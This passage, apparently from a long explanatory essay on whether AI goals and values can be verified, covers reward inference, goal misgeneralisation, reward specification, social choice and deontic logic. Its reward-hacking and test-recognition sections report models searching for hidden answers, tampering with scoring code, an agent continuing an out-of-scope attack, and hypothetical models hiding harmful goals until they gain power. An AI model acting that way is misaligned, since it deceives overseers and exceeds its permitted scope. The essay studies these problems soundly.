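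Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a preference for small rewards. This rule gives a definite answer, but the system's real reward function may not be the one it picks.

### What mistakes and new environments reveal

A tester can learn more about a robot's goals if it makes occasional mistakes than if it acts perfectly. If it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, the tester can estimate how much reward each mistake loses. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved exactly what remains unknown about an agent's rewards even with unlimited data. If the agent always acts optimally, its behaviour cannot reveal any change to the rewards that leaves the same actions best in every state. If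 it chooses noisily, with the probability of an action rising exponentially with its value, only two kinds of change remain hidden.

One is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose γ is 0.9, the robot originally gets 1 for every step that ends at the charger, and Φ is 10 at the charger and 0 elsewhere. After shaping, the robot gets 10 for arriving, 0 for staying and −10 for leaving. Arriving and staying was worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 before shaping, and it is still worth 10. A robot with either reward function would behave the same way and make the same mistakes. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, because shaping does not change which policies are optimal in any environment.

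The other kind of change, which can be dangerous, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a system prescribes a drug that works for half of patients. It might value a success at 1 and a failure at 0, or the reverse. The drug is worth 0.5 on average either way, so the system would prescribe it equally often. If a better version works for 90 per cent of patients, prescribing it is worth 0.9 to a system that values success and 0.1 to one that values failure. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of an action's results change in a new environment, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can give that action any expected reward. The theorem applies only if rewards can depend on how an action turns out, as a medical system's rewards surely should.

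When rewards depend only on the state and the action, observing the agent in more than one environment can remove most of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch explain the ambiguity in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* by counting unknowns. The corridor robot has three squares and two actions, so there are six unknown rewards, but its behaviour gives only three independent probabilities, one for each square. That leaves three numbers free. If the tester also observes the robot with a different discount factor, or in a corridor where the effects of its actions differ enough, the two sets of observations together usually determine the rewards up to an added constant. But the proof assumes that the tester already knows how the agent turns rewards into actions, including how random its choices are and how much it discounts the future.

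### Goals and mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It divides an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all the agent's biases and errors. The agent's policy is then π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. Watching more games would not show which, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible state.

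Scientists usually deal with a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Any planner and reward function that together produce the behaviour need a program about as long as the shortest one for the behaviour itself. Three absurd explanations add almost nothing to that minimum:

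- The planner ignores rewards and simply outputs the observed behaviour, and the reward is always 0.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually does.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the agent actually does.

A realistic account of a person must also describe their biases. For example, people change how much they will pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such details make the realistic account longer than the absurd ones, but have not proved it.

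They also give an argument that does not need the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the correct reward function and add a step to the correct planner that reverses the signs back, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is hardly any longer. We therefore cannot use a preference for simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every state, so the difference doesn't matter for predicting what a fixed system will do, but it does matter for helping an agent or improving it. Suppose a hospital's AI system discharges patients too early. It may be trying to help them recover but misjudging how ill they are, or it may be trying to free up beds. If developers make the next version better at planning without changing its goal, patients will benefit in the first case but may suffer more in the second.

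### Assumptions about the agent

People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. They hope a few such assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data.

Researchers who infer the goals of language models also need assumptions. To estimate the costs behind models' medical decisions, Yamin and colleagues treated the models' stated probabilities as their real beliefs. They also assumed that the models chose with some randomness, following a standard formula that makes options with lower expected costs more likely. Without the assumption about beliefs, different costs could explain the same decision. In the earlier example, ruling the illness out would fit the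 original costs if the model really believed that the probability of illness was 0.05, not 0.2. Even with both assumptions, the method recovers only the ratios between the costs.

Wrong assumptions about how people make choices can lead to wrong conclusions about their goals. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate, although psychologists have found that people are especially impatient about short delays. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which unrealistic models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but more realistic models reduced the errors, so an imperfect model can still be useful. Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to eliminate the ambiguity or the wrong assumptions, except possibly in very narrow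 domains.

### Two goals that agree in training

A developer faces the same ambiguity when training a system, because the training may fit a goal the developer did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

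They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. A consistency test would not have detected it, because an agent that always heads right is as coherent as one that always heads for the coin.

The researchers then tried to work out what the agent was pursuing instead. To test whether it had learned to go to the wall at the end of each level, they made the wall permeable. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. In another game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

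More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned the intended goal by continuing to train on the changed levels, without receiving reward information there.

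These remedies all used levels in which the coin was not at the end. Such levels are easy to make once someone notices that "get the coin" and "go right" are different goals. It is much harder to list everything that happened to accompany patients' recovery in a medical system's training data.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, as models may have done in the safety-benchmark experiment that Großmann described in 2026. Suppose a model refuses 99.9 per cent of harmful requests that look like benchmark questions, but only 90 per cent of those that look like ordinary use. A tester who runs 3,000 benchmark questions will estimate the first figure accurately but learn nothing about the second, and running more of the same questions won't change that.

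A model may answer differently in tests without intending to deceive, because it has learned that questions in the style of a test usually precede a refusal. Any goal that a tester infers from its answers may then explain only its behaviour in tests. Testers can reduce this problem by building tests from records of real use and checking whether the model can distinguish the tests from real use. No such records exist for situations that have never occurred, such as an AI system controlling a country's critical infrastructure, so testers can only simulate those situations.

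### Arvan's argument

The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a Scientific American article, that no amount of evidence from a model's choices could show which goal it has learned. He compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until a certain date, when the model gains power over humanity, and to lie from then on. Both rules fit all the evidence before that date. Because any future date would do, infinitely many harmful rules fit any finite set of tests. Arvan concludes that AI safety researchers are attempting the impossible, and that society should control AI as it controls people, through police, military and social practices.

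The argument resembles a puzzle the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule that emeralds are green, but also the rule that they are green until some future date and blue afterwards. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of gravity, which has worked every year so far but might stop next year.

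The number of alternatives does not determine how probable they are. If someone gives the honest rule a probability of 0.9 and the harmful ones 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, the infinitely many harmful rules add up to only 0.1. Arvan's remedy also relies on induction, because the evidence that police and social incentives work is finite. The infinite list of rules therefore gives no more reason to doubt an AI's goals than to doubt that all emeralds are green.

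Arvan's stronger point is that there are particular reasons to worry about some of these rules in AI systems. Unlike an emerald in a laboratory, a model may detect that it is being tested. A model with a harmful goal might also achieve more by concealing that goal until it has power. This makes a change of behaviour outside tests much more plausible than a change on an arbitrary date. How plausible it is depends on the system, and researchers have to test that by experiment.

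A reply to the LessWrong post points out that engineers do not rely only on tests. Nobody could test every pair of numbers a chip might have to divide. Intel adopted formal verification after a division error in its Pentium chip led to a recall that cost $475 million in 1994. A proof about a program can cover every future date, just as the proof about insertion sort covered lists of every length. But such a proof needs a precise specification, which Intel had for division and nobody has for telling the truth. Arvan's argument is a good reason not to rely on tests alone, but it does not show that every other method must fail.

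### Measures of goal-directedness

A tester can also ask how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a goal at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random:

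score = average of [log P(action) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and P(action) is the probability that a model of an agent pursuing the goal assigns to the system's action. The model is otherwise as random as possible, and the tester adjusts the model's skill level to give the best predictions.

Suppose a mouse has cheese to its left or right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because its behaviour is equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that a tester could distinguish these two mice by making the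 score negative when the system does worse than chance.

The goal-directedness score cannot reliably distinguish a system's means from its ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, it will score at least as high for pursuing the step as for pursuing the outcome. For example, a medical system that could influence recovery only by controlling the supply of drugs would score at least as high for controlling the supply as for helping patients recover.

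The score can also be higher for a goal that is narrower than the true one. In a small grid world, the researchers made the target area larger and larger for agents that acted optimally. The agents' score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying to reach it. But the agents always went to the nearest part of the target, so they still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching only that part.

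*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* proposes a different score, based on two ways of generating policies at random, one of which tends to produce more goal-directed policies. The score is the probability that this method generates the system's policy, divided by the probability that the other method does.

A major difficulty with language models is deciding which outcomes to measure. Any system that always takes the same action in the same state gets the maximum score for the goal of taking those actions, just as any behaviour maximises some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. The tester has to choose outcomes beyond the text, and a low score may only mean that they chose the wrong ones. The result can depend heavily on what the tester measures. In Zhou and Ackerman's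 experiment, models showed clear preferences in their choices but not in the quality of their work.

### Evidence from inside the system

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers might learn more by working out the algorithm inside a neural network, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. This could help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a planner that ignores rewards and one that searches for the most rewarding action can behave identically but work differently inside. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues thought the field was at an early stage and that behavioural measures were more practical. Yamin and colleagues still inferred models' preferences from their outputs in 2026, as did Zhou and Ackerman.

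Evidence from inside a network can also mislead. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward to help train the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall, but the actor went straight through. To establish that something inside a network represents its goal, researchers need to show that it controls the network's actions, for example by altering it and checking that the behaviour changes as expected.

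Observations of a network's interior can distinguish between rules that fit all the same test results, even though, as Arvan objects, these observations are also finite. A model that will start lying on a certain date needs some mechanism for detecting the date, and researchers can look for one. If they find nothing, the model is less likely to be following that rule, though a search through billions of parameters could have missed the mechanism.

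## Can human values be written down precisely enough to verify?

To prove that an AI system's goals are good, someone would have to define "good" as precisely as the two conditions in the insertion sort example define sorting. Großmann separates this into three problems: choosing the target, finding out what people want and what effects actions will have, and keeping up as the target changes.

### Choosing a target

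The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets. Suppose a patient asks an AI system that manages their care for something stronger for back pain. The system could align with any of the following:

- Instructions: it does what the patient says, and orders the strongest drug available.
- Expressed intentions: it does what the patient means, and looks for a drug that relieves the pain and is safe with their other medicines.
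- Revealed preferences: it does what the patient's behaviour suggests they prefer, and stops booking physiotherapy because they keep missing it.
- Informed preferences: it does what the patient would want if they were rational and knew the facts, such as the risk of addiction.
- Interests: it does what is objectively best for the patient, whether or not they would agree.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do by the standards of an individual or a society, which may mean saving a scarce drug for somebody in greater need.

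Each target has faults. A system that follows instructions literally can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score kept circling instead of finishing the race. Intentions can be misinformed or cruel. The preferences people reveal through their choices include addictions and spite, and people who have had hard lives may have learned to want little. Better information does not solve this, because a well-informed person can still want to hurt somebody. Serving a person's interests can also be wrong, because people can benefit from things they have no right to, such as stolen goods.

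Gabriel favours values as the target because moral principles can combine the other targets. For example, a system might follow its user's wishes unless doing so would harm someone else. This leaves open which principles to use and who should choose them.

### Finding out what people want

A developer who settles on informed preferences cannot discover them by watching patients' choices, because many different goals can explain the same choices. Developers of language models therefore also write down principles and ask people which of two answers fits those principles better.

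Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine how they should be applied. If a patient asks whether their treatment is likely to fail, honesty and kindness may favour different answers. Razeghi cites findings that when people use principles to compare two answers, the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of cases, so people must use their own judgement. A proof that a model follows the written principles would not show what it does in those cases.

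### What a reward function can express

In reinforcement learning, a goal is written as a reward function. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. If that is right, specifying a goal only requires choosing the rewards.

Researchers usually use Markov reward functions, which depend on the current state and action but not on what happened earlier. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that such a function can make any fixed policy optimal by rewarding only the action the policy prescribes in each state. But to write that function, a designer would already need to know the right action in every state.

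Many goals allow more than one course of action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function captures. In their simplest example, an agent has the same two actions available in each of two states and must choose a different action in each state.

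A hospital system might face such a task. It gives a patient one dose in the morning and one in the evening, choosing drug X or drug Y each time. Either order is fine, but two doses of the same drug are dangerous. Let m(X) be the reward for giving X in the morning, e(X) the reward for giving it in the evening, and so on. For X followed by Y to beat X twice, we need

m(X) + e(Y) > m(X) + e(X), so e(Y) > e(X).

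For Y followed by X to beat Y twice, we need

m(Y) + e(X) > m(Y) + e(Y), so e(X) > e(Y).

No numbers satisfy both. The safety of the evening dose depends on the morning dose, but a Markov reward for the evening dose cannot.

Abel and colleagues also found such tasks when they generated sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward function. They describe an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function in polynomial time or reports that none exists. But the algorithm needs a complete description of the environment, and a task may have a suitable reward function in each of two hospitals even if no single one works in both.

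The designer can repair the dosing example by including the morning's drug in the description of the evening's state. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals need no such repair. They proved that a Markov reward function can represent preferences over histories if and only if the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and one more, and they published a formal version of the theorem in Lean. The extra axiom requires every event t to have a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that

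u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

for all continuations A and B. An event may therefore shrink the difference between two continuations but cannot reverse it. In the dosing example, Y is the better evening dose after X and the worse one after Y, so no such discounts exist.

If preferences satisfy only the original four axioms, a reward function still exists, but it may have to depend on the entire history, which an agent may be unable to store. Similarly, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) says that reward functions can encode any desired behaviour if the designer drops the Markov assumption, though they may not be the best way to encode norms.

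The original four axioms exclude some goals too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot represent values that cannot be compared, as some people think justice and mercy are. A reward function also cannot represent some ordinary limits. Suppose a clinic wants to treat as many patients as possible with at most 2 expected complications a week. Plan A treats 10 patients with 1 expected complication, and plan B treats 14 with 3. The clinic prefers A because B breaks the limit.

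Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the clinic must close for the week. Plan A then treats 5 patients on average with 0.5 complications, and plan B treats 7 with 1.5. Both are within the limit, so the clinic prefers B. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that maximising one quantity subject to a limit on the average of another does not always reduce to maximising a reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines further cases, including goals that involve risk aversion.

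These limits affect which moral theories a designer can easily use. Gabriel notes that reward maximisation closely resembles utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. Many other theories treat rights as constraints that no total benefit can outweigh, and a system that learns by maximising reward may not reliably respect them.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Even if a suitable reward function exists, the designer may write down a different one. Suppose a robot cleans rooms A, B and C, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. The designer's proxy reward assigns them 3, 1 and 1, perhaps because the owner complained most about room A. Switching from cleaning B and C to cleaning only A would then be reward hacking, because it raises the proxy from 2 to 3 while lowering the true value from 2 to 1.

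Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total reward under each function. If no such policies exist, improving the proxy can never make things worse.

Some proxies meet this standard only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose cleaning each of rooms A, B and C is worth 1, but the owner forgets room C, so the proxy gives 1 each for A and B and nothing for C. If the robot always cleans a definite set of rooms, the proxy never ranks a worse set above a better one. But if the robot can act at random, the proxy is hackable. Cleaning A with probability 0.6 and otherwise doing nothing scores 0.6 on the proxy, while cleaning only C scores 0, even though their true values are 0.6 and 1.

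Skalse and colleagues prove that if an environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent may use any random policy, a proxy reward is unhackable only in two cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

The proof is simplest for an agent that can pick a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. Suppose the true reward and the proxy agree on which policy is best and which is worst, but disagree about a third. By the true reward, the third policy is worth as much as a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best policy and otherwise the worst. By the proxy, it is worth only as much as the same gamble with a 60 per cent chance. Switching from the third policy to a gamble with a 70 per cent chance then raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. To prevent this, the two percentages must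 be equal for every policy, so the two functions must rank all policies identically.

The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies that differ in their effects, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. But training usually adjusts a model's probabilities in tiny steps rather than choosing from such a list.

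A hackable proxy may still do no harm in practice. A reward for washing dishes ranks one clean plate above solving climate change, but Skalse and colleagues note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their definition of hackability too restrictive and offers one that compares the results of optimisation with an existing reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this newer definition to say that a reasonable proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference policy.

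Suppose the reference robot cleans rooms B and C. If a new robot has time to clean either A or both B and C, maximising the 3-1-1 proxy makes it clean only A, which counts as hacking. If it has time for all three rooms, it cleans them all, and no hacking occurs. This standard is more realistic, but to apply it the developer has to know the true value of both policies, and the proxy was supposed to make that unnecessary.

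The stricter theorem matters for attempts to prove a system safe by giving it a narrow task. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward for the task is a proxy for people's broader values and will be hackable. A proof that the system maximises its reward would therefore not rule out harm to anything the reward omits.

### Reward hacking in current models

Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when their code passes hidden tests, a proxy for solving the problem. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, three times each, after removing the answers from the environment and blocking the internet. Nearly every model still searched for the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks. The models looked first in the project's own records and then elsewhere on the machine. Gui attributes this behavior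 to earlier training in environments that did contain the answers. Legitimate work can also involve searching the machine, so some of the searches Gui counted may not have been attempts to cheat.

How often models reward hack varies widely. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 frontier models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that scores the work. At least one model never took a shortcut. When models did take shortcuts, they wrote out a reason in 72 per cent of cases, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

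Reinforcement learning may make the problem worse. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases, and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the survey warns against combining rates from different studies. Some published rates are probably too low. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating.

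Models sometimes cheat even when they understand what people want. Großmann quotes an AI agent from a 2026 hacking incident investigated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. A clearer statement of the goal would probably not have stopped it.

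### Combining many people's values

So far the target has belonged to one person or organisation. Suppose instead that three patients' representatives rank three uses for a hospital's spare money.

| Representative | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Emergency care | Prevention | Nursing |
| Ben | Prevention | Nursing | Emergency care |
| Cal | Nursing | Emergency care | Prevention |

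Of three representatives, Ann and Cal prefer emergency care to prevention, Ann and Ben prefer prevention to nursing, and Ben and Cal prefer nursing to emergency care. Each representative's preferences are coherent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so an AI system that followed the majority would fail a test of transitivity.

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that changing the voting rule cannot fully solve the problem. If there are at least three options and at least two voters, no rule can turn every possible combination of rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking while meeting three conditions:

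- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the result.

A points system, for example, violates the condition about pairs. If a first choice earns 2 points and a second choice 1, all three options above tie with 3 points each. If Ben then moves nursing ahead of prevention, emergency care still has 3 points but prevention falls to 2. The group now prefers emergency care to prevention, although nobody has changed their mind about those two.

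Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule for combining people's preferences uses only their rankings. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) sets the theorem aside because AI systems may not face the same restrictions. A system that knew how strongly people felt could add up their utilities, but only on a common scale, and choosing that scale is a value judgement. The zero point and unit of each person's utility function are arbitrary, so people's choices do not show whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss.

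### Impossibility theorems about populations

Eckersley relies instead on theorems from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved many of them. One of the simplest involves four worlds, if we measure welfare on a scale where any life above 0 is worth living:

1. A million people all have a welfare of 100.
2. The same million people have 101, and a very large number of additional people have 1.
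3. As many people as in world 2 all have 2.
4. The same number of people all have 3.

World 2 seems no worse than world 1, because the original people are better off and the others have lives worth living. World 3 seems at least as good as world 2 if the additional group is large enough, because it is perfectly equal and almost everyone gains. World 4 is better than world 3, because everyone is better off. But many people also believe that a population with excellent lives, such as world 1, is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living, such as world 4. These judgements form a cycle, so no utility function fits them all.

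Eckersley argues that this is a practical problem for systems that allocate doctors' time or laboratory tests, because they trade off the length and quality of many people's lives. Learning the objective from people does not help, because the conflicting judgements are people's own. A weighted compromise between total and average welfare may look sensible for today's population, but the total can overwhelm the average if the population grows much larger.

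A precise specification is still possible under the theorem, because a designer could reject one of the four judgements. Some philosophers, for example, defend the view that world 4 is better than world 1. But any complete ranking of populations must violate at least one judgement that many people find obvious. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into AI systems while there is so little agreement about it.

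### Großmann's claim that alignment is not well defined

Großmann concludes that alignment is not well defined, because it assumes a stable and identifiable set of human intentions or values. People's values differ, conflict with one another and change over time. Even removing bias from a language model requires contested choices. One method removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", so its designers had to judge which associations were harmful stereotypes.

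AI systems can also change the values people use to judge them, which Großmann calls performative target shift. People who deal with AI systems every day may become more willing to let them act independently. A system that oversteps its users' limits now might count as aligned a few years later, partly because of its own influence. Judging alignment by people's values on a fixed date would avoid this, but a certificate of alignment would become less relevant as those values changed.

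These arguments show that the phrase "human values" does not identify a single target, but not that every target is vague. Großmann accepts that developers can specify narrow targets, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions. Großmann also cites Eckersley's work as evidence that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand. But the theorems in that work apply to objectives that rank every pair of outcomes with certainty, and Eckersley proposes objectives that leave some pairs unranked or uncertain.

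### Principles chosen by a fair process

Gabriel doubts that anyone could persuade the whole world of a single moral theory, even a true one, and so looks for a fair way to choose principles. One approach is to find principles, such as human rights, that people already accept for different reasons. Another is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls. Gabriel suggests that people choosing this way would want AI to be safe and might insist that it benefit the worst off. A third approach is for people to choose principles by discussion and voting.

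Gabriel and Keeling developed the idea of a fair process further in 2025. Großmann replies that this idea replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. That is true, but the change may still be progress, because people who disagree about policies often accept the same way of deciding between them.

A greater difficulty for verification is that people may agree on the words for their values but not on what those words mean. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found they shared five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed substantially on what these meant and how to apply them. Some people judge fairness only by how a system makes decisions, while others also consider who benefits. A fair process for choosing a specification can make it legitimate without making it precise enough for a proof.

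### Objectives that keep uncertainty about values

Eckersley recommends that AI systems represent uncertainty about values explicitly. One way is to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. In the cycle of four worlds, the designer must leave at least two pairs unranked, because if only one were unranked, the other three rankings would determine its order by transitivity.

Another way is to give each comparison a probability. Any consistent ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more. For a cycle of n steps, at least one must be 1/n or more.

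Such a system might act only if its preferred option is more likely to be the best than the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. If the margin is 50 percentage points, a system that gives treatment A a 70 per cent chance of being better and treatment B a 30 per cent chance would ask. A verifier could in principle check that the system follows this rule, but not that its probabilities are reasonable. Somebody also has to choose the margin, and a patient may suffer while the system waits for an answer.

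Eckersley conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives would not try to disempower people unless those people threatened a wide range of objectives. There is no proof of this yet.

### Specifying what must not happen

A developer can avoid many of these disagreements by specifying only what a system must not do. Gabriel notes that negative rights, such as protection from violence, have much wider support than positive rights to goods and services, though they give guidance in fewer situations. Such limits also avoid some of the trouble with proxies, because the system does not have to maximise anything to respect them. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning as one possible alternative to pure reward maximisation.

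The limits must still be precise, and "do no harm" is as hard to specify as "do good". Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, expresses this as an inequality:

I(O; S) < H(O)

Here O is whether something is really harmful, S is the specification, H(O) is the uncertainty about O, and I(O; S) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The inequality means that some uncertainty always remains. But information theory alone allows the two sides to be equal. The strict inequality depends on Young's assumption that harm is ambiguous and no specification fully determines it, so it restates the difficulty more than it proves it.

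Young proposes physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that hardware would enforce regardless of what the software did. "The arm never pushes with a force above 50 newtons" is precise enough to verify, and people with very different values can accept it. But a hospital robot could satisfy this limit without ever leaving its charger, or while handing patients the wrong drugs.

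## What do computer-checked proofs about ethical behaviour show?

A limit of 50 newtons is easy to verify because it leaves out almost everything that makes conduct right or wrong. Some researchers have tried to make more of ethics checkable by computer. They write moral rules, or whole moral theories, as logical formulas, then use software to prove what follows from them or to prove that a program obeys them.

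### Obligation and permission as formulas

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. It adds a symbol O to ordinary logic, so that O(p) means "p ought to be the case". An act is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permissible if it is not forbidden. Logicians usually count O(p) as true when p is true in every ideal world, meaning every possible situation in which everyone meets their obligations. A further axiom guarantees that at least one ideal world exists, so no act can be both obligatory and forbidden.

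Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, give an example with two hospital robots. One can end a patient's life support, and the other can delay the delivery of pain medication. A simplified version of one of their ethical codes has three rules:

1. O(life support stays on)
2. O(medication arrives on time)
3. O(if life support stays on and medication arrives on time, the outcome is the best one)

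In every ideal world, life support stays on by rule 1 and medication arrives on time by rule 2, so by rule 3 the outcome is the best one. Because this holds in every ideal world, the best outcome is obligatory. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, confirmed this in about 2.6 seconds by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that some other outcome was permissible.

The proof concerns what ought to happen, so it does not rule out a robot that breaks the rules. "The best one" is also only a label for an outcome. Furbach and colleagues include an opposite, equally consistent code that obliges the robots to end life support and delay medication, and they label its outcome the worst. If someone swapped the labels, the prover would confirm that the cruel code leads to the best outcome.

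This simple logic can produce a contradiction once somebody has broken a rule. Suppose a robot ought not to give the wrong drug, and it ought to be that if the robot gives the right drug, it does not call the emergency team. If it gives the wrong drug, it ought to call the team. When it gives the wrong drug, the first two rules imply that it ought not to call the team, and the third implies that it ought to, although the instructions are sensible. Many logicians therefore write O(A | B), meaning that A ought to be the case given B. "Call the team, given the wrong drug" then no longer conflicts with "don't call the team, given the right drug".

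Other logics add time. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) uses deontic temporal logic, which has an operator G for "always", to state ethical requirements for research that uses people's financial data to study their mental health. In such a logic, one can write

G(no consent → O(do not collect data))

to mean that whenever a person has not consented, the system ought not to collect their data. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, describe a similar logic that Priya and Rao proposed in 2025. Priya and Rao used it to state requirements of fairness and explainability, and applied theorem provers to a loan-prediction system and to COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend. A proof of this kind can establish that a system meets one definition of fairness, but people disagree about the definition.

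### Choosing the least unethical plan

Sometimes every available action breaks a rule. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) proved in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that a program can reliably pick the least unethical plan according to a given ranking, where a higher rank means a worse violation. An earlier paper by the same team, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, works through the example of an unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off.

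| Plan | What it risks (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Damaging itself (1), hitting runway lights (2) |
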